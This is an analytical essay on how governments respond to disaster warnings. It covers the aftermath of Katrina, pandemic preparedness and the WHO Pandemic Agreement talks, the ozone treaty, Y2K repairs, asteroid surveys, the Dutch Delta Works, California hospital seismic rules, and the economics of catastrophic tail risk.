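Texas followed the fourth pattern fairly closely after 2011, and Birkland thinks the first three are common. In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, Birkland (2009) calls the reports written in those cases "fantasy documents" and argues that their purpose is to prove that somebody in authority has "done something". An agency may publish one within weeks, before anyone could have established what went wrong, and its lessons often match what the writers already wanted.

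He concedes that it is hard to test whether anyone learned from a disaster. A new law doesn't prove that they did, and neither does a decade without another disaster, because the hazard may not have returned. *Lessons We Don’t Learn*, a study of emergency responders, similarly reports repeated mistakes, but describes its evidence as anecdotal.

### How long attention lasts

In late 2006, a year after Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents polled put work on the levees, pumps and flood walls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. In a 2008 poll, only 2% named hurricane protection or the levees as a top concern. Neil Malhotra, who reports both polls in Good Authority, a political science website, thinks interest faded once the disaster left the news.

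The drop was probably real, but it was smaller than the difference between the two figures. The first question seems to have been about priorities for rebuilding and the second about concerns in general, which would have included crime, jobs and housing. Engineers had also repaired many of the levees by 2008, so residents had less reason to worry.

More importantly, the work continued after people stopped naming it as a concern. Congress paid for a new system of levees, walls and gates, costing about $14.5 billion, which held against Hurricane Ida in 2021. A levee needs maintenance but stays in place after people stop thinking about floods, whereas demand for flood insurance fades because households have to keep choosing to buy it.

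The best time to make a town safer is during rebuilding, because the work is happening anyway. But Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* describes how residents and officials lose interest in mitigation once reconstruction starts, since they want their homes and schools back quickly. From 1988 to mid-1996, the federal government spent less than 2% as much on its main grants for mitigation after disasters as it did on general relief.

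How long a change lasts also depends on its legal form. Project Impact, the programme that paid communities to plan for disasters, began in 1997 as an initiative of FEMA's director. A new administration ended it in 2001, saying it was ineffective, and members of Congress tried and failed to restore $25 million for it. Supporters credited the programme with limiting damage when an earthquake shook Seattle that year, but it was too new for there to be much evidence either way. The earthquake programme of 1977, which was based on an act of Congress and had a profession to defend it, survived.

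### Pandemics before 2020

Governments prepared for pandemics before COVID-19, sometimes without waiting for one to happen. In 2003 a dangerous strain of bird flu began to infect people in Southeast Asia. It never infected more than 120 people in a year, but DeLeo and colleagues report that the threat led American policy makers to revisit how the government managed health emergencies and who was liable for harm from vaccines. Just eight more human cases were associated with about a third more mentions of emerging diseases in the Congressional Record.

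This counts against the claim that societies always wait for a disaster before acting. Unlike great earthquakes, bird flu produced a slowly rising count of cases, which showed officials that the danger was real while there was still time to prepare.

Britain had long planned for a flu pandemic too. In 2016 the government rehearsed one in an exercise called Cygnus, and officials concluded that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. The government later said it had acted on the recommendations. Its risk register also included new infectious diseases, but with an estimate of up to 100 deaths. That may have been fair for another outbreak like SARS, a coronavirus that killed more than 770 people worldwide between 2002 and 2004, but the estimate gave officials little reason to plan for a coronavirus that spread more easily.

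In 2019 many people believed that Britain was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, published in July 2024, calls this belief "dangerously mistaken". Heather Hallett, the inquiry's chair, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and the government had never properly tested it. When COVID-19 arrived, officials neither applied nor adapted the strategy, and eventually abandoned it. Britain also had no system that it could quickly expand to test people, trace their contacts and isolate the infected. Pulse's *Overrun health service had no chance of coping with pandemic* reports that Hallett also found that governments had failed to learn from earlier exercises and outbreaks.

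Hallett was judging with hindsight, and planning for flu was sensible because flu had caused several earlier pandemics. It is harder to excuse leaving out measures that work against many diseases. Contact tracing would have been useful against SARS, so planners did not need to predict COVID-19 to see its value. Unlike TEPCO at Fukushima, British officials had acted on the warning, but too narrowly, and had then overestimated how much protection they had.

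### Did COVID-19 work as a triggering event?

COVID-19 dominated politics in 2020, but Congress responded mostly by providing relief. DeLeo and colleagues examined the 11 pandemic laws that Congress passed between March and the third quarter of that year. One provided $8.3 billion for the public health response, and another authorised $2 trillion for payments to households, loans to businesses, support for hospitals and other aid. None of them changed institutions to prevent another pandemic.

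This is a reasonable way to spend money during an emergency, and a study finished in early 2021 could not show what legislators would do later. DeLeo and colleagues thought Congress would probably reform public health once the pandemic receded. They suggest that the effect of an outbreak depends on how fast cases build up and how long it lasts:

| | Short outbreak | Long outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Cases build slowly | Ebola in the 1990s and 2000s: little interest in Washington | Bird flu: time to prepare in advance |
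| Cases build quickly | SARS: a burst of attention that soon faded | COVID-19: several chances to act, with relief taking priority |

Each box contains only one or two outbreaks, so the scheme describes what happened more than it predicts. It does help explain why a few hundred cases of bird flu led to more preparation than some larger outbreaks did, because officials facing a fast epidemic have to deal with the patients they already have.

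The pandemic may also have made people less responsive to other disasters. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) compares Google searches for 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the pandemic, and finds that interest fell significantly during it and stayed lower afterwards. The paper proposes that an excess of information and misinformation, along with political polarisation, caused the decline. But six storms per period is a small sample, and hurricanes differ greatly in strength and in where they land. People may also have moved from Google to other sources of news. The result is a reason to doubt that the next disaster will get as much attention as Katrina did, but it is not strong evidence that COVID-19 caused the decline.

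### What remained by late 2026

Congress did pass some modest reforms. In December 2022 it created a White House office for pandemic preparedness and made the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention subject to Senate confirmation. Other preparations did not last. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines using mRNA, the method that had produced some of the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year. The department argued that other kinds of vaccine were safer and gave broader protection.

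In Britain, Hallett recommended a simpler emergency system, an independent body to oversee preparedness, and a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry gave the country's four governments six months to respond, and all had done so by January 2025. Britain held a large exercise, Pegasus, that autumn. The risk register now rates a pandemic from an unknown pathogen as catastrophic. These are real but cheap improvements, and as Cygnus showed, an exercise is useful only if somebody then pays to fix the problems it exposes.

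The largest international result is the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that the World Health Assembly adopted on May 20, 2025, according to the World Health Organization (WHO). But countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex under which governments would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and, in return, get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. The assembly had also strengthened the existing international rules on health emergencies a year earlier.

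This is the port town's problem on a larger scale. A country that reports a new virus early may immediately lose trade and tourism, while everybody else benefits from the warning. It also has less reason to share samples of the virus if richer countries will then buy up the vaccine.

Negotiators missed the original deadline of May 2026. They now aim to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reported that in November Brazil's ambassador described considerable progress on both access and benefits. Two months earlier, delegates were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential".

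People close to the talks disagree about whether the delay matters. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Third World Network, describes delegates who saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. In Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), one of the agreement's original negotiators argues the opposite. If Kingdon is right, the negotiator has the better case, because a carefully drafted annex will achieve little if governments have lost interest by the time they are asked to ratify it.

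Interest in pandemics appears to be falling. Peltz (2026), in *UN tries to build momentum on pandemic preparedness*, reports that pandemics no longer dominated the annual gathering of world leaders in September 2026, despite a fast-growing Ebola outbreak in Congo. Wars, natural disasters and artificial intelligence took up most of the attention. Countries had meant to approve a declaration on pandemics by consensus that month. The draft, the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), includes an admission that the world is "still insufficiently prepared".

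The United States, which had left the WHO in January, objected, as did a few other countries. The General Assembly adopted the declaration on October 12 by 153 votes to 3 (allAfrica, 2026). The declaration is not binding, so the vote is better evidence of governments' attitudes than of what they will spend. Nearly seven years after the first cases, most governments still supported preparing for pandemics, but their main agreement on doing so was not yet in force.

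### Overreaction

A disaster can also lead governments to overreact, or to focus so much on preventing a repeat that they neglect other possible disasters. The event often reveals little about the risk, which experts may have understood for years.

The reorganisation of American emergency management after September 11 is a well-documented example. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, argues that the attacks exposed failures of intelligence and security but few problems with emergency management. In New York, officials lost their emergency centre and set up another, and the response at the Pentagon was reasonably well organised. Congress nevertheless moved FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security and took away the agency's responsibility for preparedness.

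The new department concentrated on terrorism. It gave local governments money to buy equipment for dealing with chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, but spread the money so widely that some small cities had plenty while New York and Washington had too little. It gave less attention to natural hazards, even though hurricanes and floods were certain to return. Federal officials also wrote a national response plan for directing local emergency services from Washington. The plan was only months old when Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005.

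The extent of the harm this did is disputed. FEMA had begun to decline before the attacks, when the administration cancelled Project Impact. The White House argued that Katrina would have overwhelmed any agency, and Birkland accepts that it might have. New Orleans also failed to carry out its own emergency plan. Birkland's case that the reorganisation weakened the country's capacity to handle natural disasters doesn't depend on Katrina, but Katrina prompted Congress to reverse part of the reorganisation in 2006 by giving FEMA back its responsibility for preparedness.

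## Are cheaper remedies adopted sooner?

Lists of famous disasters cannot show whether cheaper remedies are adopted sooner, because inquiries study only the disasters that happened. Suppose experts warn about 1,000 separate hazards, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and the owners promptly fix 800 of them. Over 30 years, about 26% of the 200 neglected hazards, or 52, lead to disasters, and inquiries find an ignored warning behind each. If the owners had fixed only 200 hazards, there would be about 208 disasters, and inquiries would again find an ignored warning behind each. The inquiries therefore reveal little about how common neglect is. They also miss neglected hazards that did no harm and warnings about dangers that were never real.

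To build a fair sample, a researcher could start from warnings, taking every hazard on an official list from 1990, recording what the remedy would have cost then and who would have paid, and following each hazard for decades whether or not a disaster followed. The sample would have to include false alarms and owners who acted without publicity. Somebody who did not know the outcome should judge how credible each warning was, since a later disaster makes any warning look more credible. The NTSB's list of 72 bridges is close to such a sample for one hazard, and Britain's register of 95 risks could be a starting point for many.

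The five cases below are also a biased sample, because all are well known and in each one somebody eventually acted. They are therefore better evidence of how quickly people act than of how often they do.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. DuPont, the largest producer, called the idea "purely speculative", but Americans soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half (Sunstein, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, 2007). In 1978, before anyone had measured the predicted damage, the US government banned CFCs in most sprays. The ban cost little because manufacturers had other propellants and consumers could easily do without most sprays.

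Replacing CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and electronics factories was harder and took longer. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by 1998.

In the Reagan administration, the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had wanted deep cuts in CFC use, while the Interior Department and the White House budget office resisted. In May 1987, *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore, 1987) reported an estimate from the president's Council of Economic Advisers that freezing CFC use and then cutting it by 20% would prevent about 992,900 deaths from skin cancer among Americans alive at the time or born by 2075. The council valued this at about $1.3 trillion and put the cost at no more than $13 billion, a benefit-cost ratio of about 100. Cutting use by a further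 30% would prevent another 78,700 deaths, worth $106 billion. Moore gave no cost for the further cut, but it would have been worth making even if it had cost eight times as much as the freeze and the 20% cut combined.

EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) gives the treaty an even higher benefit-cost ratio of 170, with $3,575 billion in benefits to the United States through 2075 and $21 billion in costs. Freezing CFC use would provide 93% of those benefits for a third of the cost. If the United States went beyond the treaty and cut its own use by 80%, each extra dollar spent would return only about $5 in benefits.

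These estimates assume that CFC use would otherwise grow until 2050 and that half the ozone layer would be gone by the end of the century. The council also assumed that people would not protect themselves from the stronger sunlight. But even if the EPA overstated the benefits tenfold and understated the costs threefold, the benefits would still be nearly six times the costs.

Historians disagree about whether the estimate changed anyone's mind. The National Security Archive (2024), which published Moore's memo, believes it helped win the argument in the White House. Less than six weeks after Moore sent the memo, Reagan approved every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. Grundmann (2012) argues in *Ozone Histories of Convenience* that a coalition of scientists and officials won despite Reagan's long resistance, and that cost-benefit analysis was not decisive. The Senate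 voted 80–2 for strong action, and without a treaty the courts would probably have made the EPA restrict American firms alone. The estimate may have persuaded some people who were undecided, but its effect is hard to separate from these other pressures.

The split between America and Europe shows the role of cost more clearly, because each side's position matched what the treaty would cost it. European governments had the same science but wanted only a freeze. American firms had already given up CFC sprays, while European producers still made them and exported about 40% of their CFCs, according to Robert Reinstein, an American negotiator, in an oral history for ADST, which collects diplomats' recollections. DuPont was also further ahead with substitutes than its British rival, Imperial Chemical Industries. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that CFCs were becoming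 less profitable for DuPont and that international rules offered it a better market for new chemicals. The treaty was cheap for DuPont and the American government and expensive for their European counterparts.

Substitutes then became available quickly. The World Resources Institute's *Ozone Protection in the United States* reports that many American industries stopped using CFCs sooner or more cheaply than expected. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group, had predicted in *The High Cost Of Cool* that refrigeration and air conditioning alone would face costs of $44.5–99.4 billion over a decade. But that prediction was for a complete phase-out by 1996, so it doesn't show that the EPA's estimate for halving CFC use was too low.

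The rules were part of the reason the price fell. A chemical company has little reason to develop an expensive substitute while customers can still buy the original. Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, explains that American officials wanted the prospect of large cuts to make manufacturers look for alternatives. Cheaper remedies also made regulation easier, and progress on substitutes had helped persuade DuPont to support international limits in 1986.

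In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) found that officials had overestimated the total cost of 12 of 25 environmental and workplace safety rules and underestimated the cost of six. Costs were often lower than expected because a rule had reduced less pollution than planned, so its benefits may have been lower too. In *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, Morgenstern (2018) found only a slight tendency to overestimate costs and benefits in a later set of case studies.

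### Was the ozone hole a triggering event?

In May 1985, British scientists reported a huge loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. Jehn (2026) describes the discovery as a dramatic focusing event that created the urgency for a treaty, and Reinstein remembers it as a major influence on the talks. But Militello thinks it had a negligible effect on them.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gives some support to Militello's view. During the talks, scientists had not yet measured the predicted loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people in the negotiating countries lived. They did not prove that CFCs were causing the Antarctic hole until March 1988, six months after countries signed the treaty. Governments then quickly tightened the treaty, agreeing in 1990 to eliminate CFCs by 2000.

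The ozone hole cannot explain the spray ban of 1978, or America's support for international controls from 1983. It probably made agreement easier in 1987, and proof of its cause probably helped turn a 50% cut into a complete ban. Even if the hole was a triggering event, it was milder than a flood or an earthquake, because it revealed the damage before large numbers of people fell ill. IGSD expects the ozone layer to recover by 2066 (*Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer*, 2026).

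### The year-2000 fault

Early programmers saved scarce computer memory by storing only the last two digits of a year, so a computer might treat 2000 as 1900. According to EBSCO's *Y2K "Crisis"*, the computer scientist Bob Bemer published warnings in 1971 and 1979, but few people were interested. The problem received much more attention after 1993, when the engineer Peter de Jager described it in his article "Doomsday 2000".

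Some of the delay was sensible. In 1971, a company could reasonably expect to replace most of its programs before 2000, so paying to fix them would have seemed wasteful. But many old programs stayed in use, and new ones copied their date format.

Estimates of the eventual cost range from about $300 billion (The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public) to $500 billion (the upper end of a range from the Homeland Security Digital Library). A news report in the Cult Education Institute's *When does the new millennium begin?* puts American spending at $108.8 billion. Companies and governments spent this money without a disaster to prompt them.

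The known date helps explain why companies repaired their computers before 2000. A manager in 1998 knew exactly when the computers might fail and would probably still be in the job to take the blame, whereas a mayor who defers a sea wall will probably leave office before the surge arrives. The companies would also have borne most of the losses from their own failures, so they had more reason to act than a town that expects national relief.

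Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the Y2K repairs prevented a disaster or were unnecessary. Quiggin (2005), in *Y2K scare*, argues that institutions wasted most of the money they spent on them. Sceptics preferred to "fix on failure", repairing ordinary programs only when they went wrong. Suppose checking a program costs $1,000 and one in 50 would fail. Checking is worthwhile only if an average failure would do more than $50,000 of damage, which might be true of a bank's accounts but not of a school's timetable. Fixing on failure was risky, however, because many programs could have failed on the same morning, with too few programmers to repair them all.

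The sceptics' best evidence is that Russia, South Korea, and many schools and small firms did little to prepare and had few problems. There was also some evidence before the deadline. In *Y2K*, Quiggin recalls that the consultancy Gartner expected about 30% of failures to happen before 2000, in programs that dealt with future dates. If so, an organisation that had seen three minor failures by the end of 1999 could expect about seven more. Serious failures were rare throughout 1999, even among the unprepared, so there was reason to expect few in January. But the later failures might have been different, for example in machines that depended on the current date.

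The comparison between countries is weaker than it looks. Software companies distributed their corrections worldwide, so organisations that spent nothing could still benefit from them. Countries that relied less on computers also had less to repair. Some of the low figures were wrong. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* explains that the £1.6 million often quoted for the Italian government covered only its coordinating body, while Britain spent about £20 billion in total.

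Guenier, in *Y2K aftermath*, compares the repairs to fire insurance, which isn't wasted just because the house didn't burn down. He had led a British campaign for firms to prepare, so he had a reputation to defend. His comparison is fair, but people can pay too much for insurance. The research firm IDC interviewed 10,000 companies and estimated that the world had overspent by $66–76 billion (Accountancy Age, *World has massively overspent on millennium bug 'hype tax', claim researchers*). That is about 13–25% of the usual estimates of total spending. If IDC was right, most of the money was well spent. The experience of unprepared schools and firms suggests that the last rounds of checking achieved little, but it doesn't show that the original corrections were unnecessary.

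### Asteroid surveys

An asteroid about 140 metres wide could destroy a city, and one more than a kilometre wide could do damage around the world. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead, but they have to find it first. In 1992 a NASA working group proposed a network of telescopes that would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run.

In July 1994 fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, leaving dark marks visible through small telescopes. A committee of the US House of Representatives responded that month by asking for a plan to find most of the kilometre-wide asteroids near Earth. NASA adopted that goal in 1998, with a budget of about $4 million a year, and announced in 2011 that astronomers had found more than 90% of them. The impact on Jupiter barely changed what astronomers knew about the risk, but it made the danger much easier to imagine.

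Finding the smaller asteroids has taken longer. The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids* explains that Congress ordered NASA in 2005 to find 90% of the estimated 25,000 objects wider than 140 metres by 2020. Astronomers have found about 43%, and at the current rate they would need another 30 years to finish.

On February 15, 2013, an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. NASA's budget for finding asteroids then doubled, from about $20 million in 2012 to $40 million in 2014. But it had already risen fivefold between 2009 and 2012, so the explosion cannot explain the whole increase. The asteroid was far smaller than those Congress had told NASA to look for.

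NASA is building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that detects asteroids by their heat. Freethink's *World's first asteroid-hunting spacecraft to launch in 2028* puts the cost at $1.2 billion. NASA's *NEO Surveyor* now gives the launch date as no earlier than September 2027. If the telescope reaches the 90% goal ten years after launch, as planned, NASA will have met it about 17 years late.

The telescope will cost about $3.50 per American, and the United States spent about 90 times as much on fixing the year-2000 computer bug. Lack of money alone is therefore a poor explanation for the delay. But NASA has to pay for the telescope from a budget that also funds missions with more immediate scientific results, and it faces no penalty for missing the deadline.

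The United States also pays for most of the search, although the whole world benefits. Americans are about 4% of the world's people. If they received 4% of the benefits and Congress counted only those, the total benefits would have to be more than 25 times the cost for the search to be worth paying for. Congress may well care about other countries too, but it still has less reason to hurry than the total benefits suggest.

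### The Dutch Delta Works

Much of the Netherlands lies below sea level, behind dikes. In 1937 government engineers found that the dikes in the southwest were too low to withstand a severe storm. Johan van Veen, an engineer who warned about the dikes for years, worked on plans to dam the region's estuaries and so create a shorter, stronger line of defence. War and reconstruction used up money and labour, and by 1952 the government had built only a few small dams.

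On the night of January 31, 1953, a storm surge broke through dikes in the Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. The government appointed a Delta Committee within three weeks, and the resulting law took effect in 1958. The estimated cost was about 3.3 billion guilders. When engineers finished the last major barrier in 1997, the cost had risen to more than 8 billion, partly because of inflation and partly because the government replaced a planned dam across the Eastern Scheldt with movable gates to protect wildlife and shellfish.

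The high price probably contributed to the delay before 1953. But the flood did not make dams cheaper, so price can't explain why the government acted in 1953 rather than 1952. The flood showed voters and ministers what the engineers had been describing, and made further delay much harder to defend.

Price still affected how much protection the country bought. The mathematician David van Dantzig worked out for the committee how high a dike should be. Suppose raising it costs *k* for each metre, a flood would do damage *V*, and the annual probability of a flood falls exponentially as the dike gets higher, at a rate *a* per metre. At a discount rate of *r*, one more metre is no longer worth adding once the annual probability has fallen to about

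*k* × *r* ÷ (*a* × *V*)

Doubling construction costs doubles the acceptable probability of flooding, so the best dike is lower. That probability halves if the land behind the dike becomes twice as valuable. The committee recommended that defences in the most populated part of the country should withstand a water level with an annual probability of one in 10,000. Cost influenced this standard, but the work began only after a flood.

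### California's hospitals

The San Fernando earthquake of 1971 wrecked several hospitals, including a veterans' hospital whose collapse killed more than 40 people. California set stricter rules for new hospitals in 1973 but let the old ones keep operating. After the Northridge earthquake of 1994 damaged more hospitals, the state extended its rules to existing buildings. Hospitals at risk of collapse had to strengthen or replace their buildings by 2008, though some received extensions to 2013. By 2030, hospital buildings must also be able to keep working after an earthquake.

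Hospitals had trouble meeting both requirements. Before the first deadline, RAND's *SB1953 and the Challenge of Hospital Seismic Safety in California* predicted that about half of the required hospital work would miss the deadlines of 2008 and 2013. The California Hospital Association's *2030 Seismic Requirements* says that by mid-2026 all the state's hospitals will have met the standard for keeping people inside alive. That is 18 years after the original deadline, but still a substantial improvement in safety.

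The 2030 standard is much further from completion. Building Design + Construction, a trade magazine, cites a count of 674 buildings that fell short, at 251 of California's 410 hospitals. It gives an estimated cost of $34–143 billion to meet the standard. RAND's average estimate was more than $92 million per building, according to KFF Health News' *California Hospitals Scramble on Earthquake Retrofits as State Limits Extensions*. For 674 buildings, that comes to about $62 billion, which is within the statewide range.

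Hospitals have to find most of this money themselves. Debi Stebbins, who runs the public district that owns Alameda Hospital, calls the rule "an unfunded mandate". Her hospital is on an island near Oakland, and an earthquake could close the bridges and tunnels just when residents needed treatment. Keeping the hospital working would benefit the whole island, but the extra safety brings in little income in an ordinary year. RAND's *Updating the costs of compliance for California's hospital seismic safety standards* found that hospitals still faced financial difficulties after decades of spending on the work.

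Waiting has not made upgrading hospitals cheaper. RAND raised its earlier cost estimate because construction prices had gone up and modern hospitals had become more complex to build. Hope of a lower price is no reason to postpone a remedy whose cost is rising faster than other prices. Whether the 2030 standard is worth its price is a separate question, since some buildings may cost more to upgrade than the upgrade would save, especially where a nearby hospital could take the patients.

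California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2904* (2022) explains that, by January 1, 2030, owners must demolish, replace or convert buildings that don't comply with the law. But closing a hospital would harm patients immediately to protect them from an earthquake that might not come for decades. Legislators therefore find it hard to refuse extensions, and hospitals know this. The industry asked for more time, and the California Hospital Association (2024) argued that the state should put patient care before "bricks and mortar". Some small, rural and public hospitals can now apply for up to three more years. HCAI, the state agency in charge, requires applicants to have submitted a plan showing why they need longer, which at least makes it harder to ask for a delay without doing any work.

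### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Cost | Who pays | Deadline | Earlier trigger | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | $21 billion for the US through 2075 (1988 estimate) | Makers and users of CFCs | Set by the treaty | None for the spray ban; the ozone hole for the treaty, though its effect is disputed | 4 years from warning to spray ban, 13 to the treaty |
| Year-2000 fault | $300–500 billion worldwide | Owners of computers | January 1, 2000, fixed | None | More than 20 years before large-scale repairs, which owners mostly finished on time |
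| Asteroid surveys | $4 million a year at first, then $1.2 billion for a telescope | Mostly American taxpayers | 2020, missed | Comet impact of 1994; Chelyabinsk, 2013 | 6 years from the 1992 proposal to the first goal; at least 22 from the 2005 order to the telescope's launch |
| Delta Works | 3.3 billion guilders, rising to more than 8 billion | Dutch taxpayers | None before the flood | Flood of 1953 | 16 years from warning to flood, 44 more to completion |
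| California hospitals | $34–143 billion for the 2030 standard | Mostly hospitals | 2008 and 2030, both extended for some | Earthquakes of 1971 and 1994 | 23 years from the 1971 earthquake to rules for old buildings, about 32 more to meet the first standard |

The total cost of a remedy is a poor guide to how soon these societies acted. Owners finished the most expensive remedy, repairing the year-2000 fault, on time and without a disaster. The asteroid search is one of the cheapest but is running about as late as the first round of California's hospital work. Very cheap remedies show no clear pattern either. New Zealand's grid owner prepared a NZ$250,000 switching plan before any solar storm had blacked out the country, while Kerr County went without a $1 million flood-warning system.

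Cost seems to matter more when we compare remedies for the same hazard. The United States banned CFC sprays, which were easy to replace, nine years before it agreed to cut other uses. NASA found most of the largest asteroids with small budgets before it began building an expensive telescope to find the rest. The Dutch built a few small dams before the 1953 flood and the large ones after it. California's hospitals strengthened their buildings against collapse before making them able to keep working after an earthquake. The cheaper remedies came first in these cases, though often for other reasons too. Large asteroids are more dangerous and easier to see, and hospitals had an earlier legal deadline for preventing collapse. Fukushima is an exception, since TEPCO added neither the expensive wall nor the much cheaper watertight doors.

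How much a remedy costs the people who decide on it partly explains why some hazards are addressed sooner than others. Companies that repaired their computers protected their own business, and DuPont could hope to profit from the end of CFCs. A California hospital, by contrast, pays for protection that mostly benefits its community. But the asteroid search shows that a low cost isn't enough by itself, since few members of Congress would gain much by funding a telescope, even though few would lose much.

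Deadlines seem to work best when nobody can move them. Legislators could give hospitals another three years, and Congress could let NASA miss its 2020 deadline without consequences, but no one could postpone the year 2000. Most disasters have no known date, so governments can only imitate such a deadline with penalties they are willing to enforce. A fine is easier to enforce than an order to close an island's only hospital.

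Falling prices helped only with CFCs, and those prices fell partly because of regulation. Hospital construction and the Delta Works both became more expensive. An owner waiting for a cheaper remedy may not get one until a rule or a large order creates a market for it.

Five cases can disprove the claim that cheaper remedies are always adopted sooner, but they can't show how strong the tendency is. The cases differ in cost, payer, deadline and earlier triggers, so several explanations fit them equally well. Even if delay rose exactly in order of cost, that would be weak evidence. Five cases can be ordered in 120 ways, so the chance of a perfect match by luck is one in 120. But cost could mean total cost, cost per person or cost to the decision-maker, and delay could run to the first decision, the main law or the finished work. These definitions allow nine comparisons, so the chance of at least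 one perfect match by luck could be as high as 7.5%.

More reliable evidence comes from cases where the price changed for the same people, as it did with flood insurance premiums and Kilgore's drainage grants. Price had only a modest effect on householders and apparently a larger one on Kilgore. A grant programme that randomly offered similar towns different shares of the cost would be a much better test if it also recorded how long each town took to start work.

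## How should spending against the largest catastrophes be decided?

Cost-benefit analysis works for a sea wall, but it works less well for a war, pandemic or change in climate that could ruin most of the world. There are too few records to estimate the probability well, and nobody knows how bad the worst case would be. Mitigation may also cost so much that it makes society noticeably poorer.

### When the worst case decides the answer

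Losing 99% of your income is far more than twice as bad as losing half of it, so economists measure very large losses by their effect on wellbeing, or "utility", rather than in dollars. How heavily they weigh such losses depends on a number called the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If it is 2, halving people's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them. Utility is then −1 ÷ *C*, where *C* is consumption as a multiple of today's level.

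Suppose a disaster has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening, and society can pay to rule it out. With a risk aversion of 2, the most it should pay depends enormously on how bad the disaster would be:

| Consumption lost in the disaster | Expected loss | Most that society should pay |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09% of consumption | 0.9% of consumption |
| 99% | 0.099% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 0.0999% | 50% |
| 99.99% | 0.09999% | 91% |

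The expected loss is almost the same in the second and last rows, but the maximum society should pay is ten times as high in the last. Nobody can say whether a catastrophe would destroy 99% or 99.99% of consumption.

Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that doubt about the probabilities makes this worse. If outcomes follow a bell curve of known width, the chance of one six standard deviations below the average is about one in a billion. But if people have to estimate the width from about ten observations, they should put the chance at roughly one in 15,000, because the true curve may be wider than it looks. Statisticians call this higher chance of extreme outcomes a "fat tail".

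Weitzman's argument also assumes that the loss has no known limit and that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The harm from ever-worse outcomes then grows faster than their probability shrinks, so the calculation has no finite answer, however many observations people have collected. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem".

To get a finite answer, Weitzman set a floor under consumption, based on how much society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction. In his example, civilisation faces a 0.5% chance of ending and values its survival at 1,000 times consumption per person, so it should give up about 83% of its consumption to remove the risk. With a multiple of 100, which he thought about right for a single human life, the same formula gives 33%. The answer depends heavily on this multiple, which nobody knows how to measure for a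 whole civilisation.

William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions do not hold in many uncertain situations, so it applies much less widely than Weitzman suggested. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) gives the example of an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. On Weitzman's assumptions about utility, society should pay even if the chance of an impact were one divided by a number written as 1 followed by a million zeros. In practice, societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

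To check how fat the tail is in practice, Nordhaus also examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Collapses were fairly common, but the worst ones were rare enough that they would dominate the calculation only if risk aversion were about 4 or more, which he considered unusually high. Other economists put it anywhere from 2 to 5 or higher, so the worst collapses could still dominate. National collapses are also an imperfect guide to global ones, because a country can get help from abroad, which a ruined world could not, and no economic record can include an extinction.

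Nordhaus's strongest point is that Weitzman's model contains no policies. If nothing we can afford would prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes should not affect what we spend. He suggests a test using rules for building near an earthquake fault. Planners first set a safe distance between houses and the fault by considering only earthquakes with an annual probability of at least 1%, then recalculate it as they include rarer ones, down to 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. The rarest earthquakes matter little if the distance settles at around 100 metres, but they dominate the decision if it keeps growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres.

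Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied that removing the infinity does not solve the problem, because if analysts cap the loss or cut off the tail, the answer depends on where they set the limit. The table above supports this. He wanted economists to keep using cost-benefit analysis but to show how much their results changed under different assumptions about extremes.

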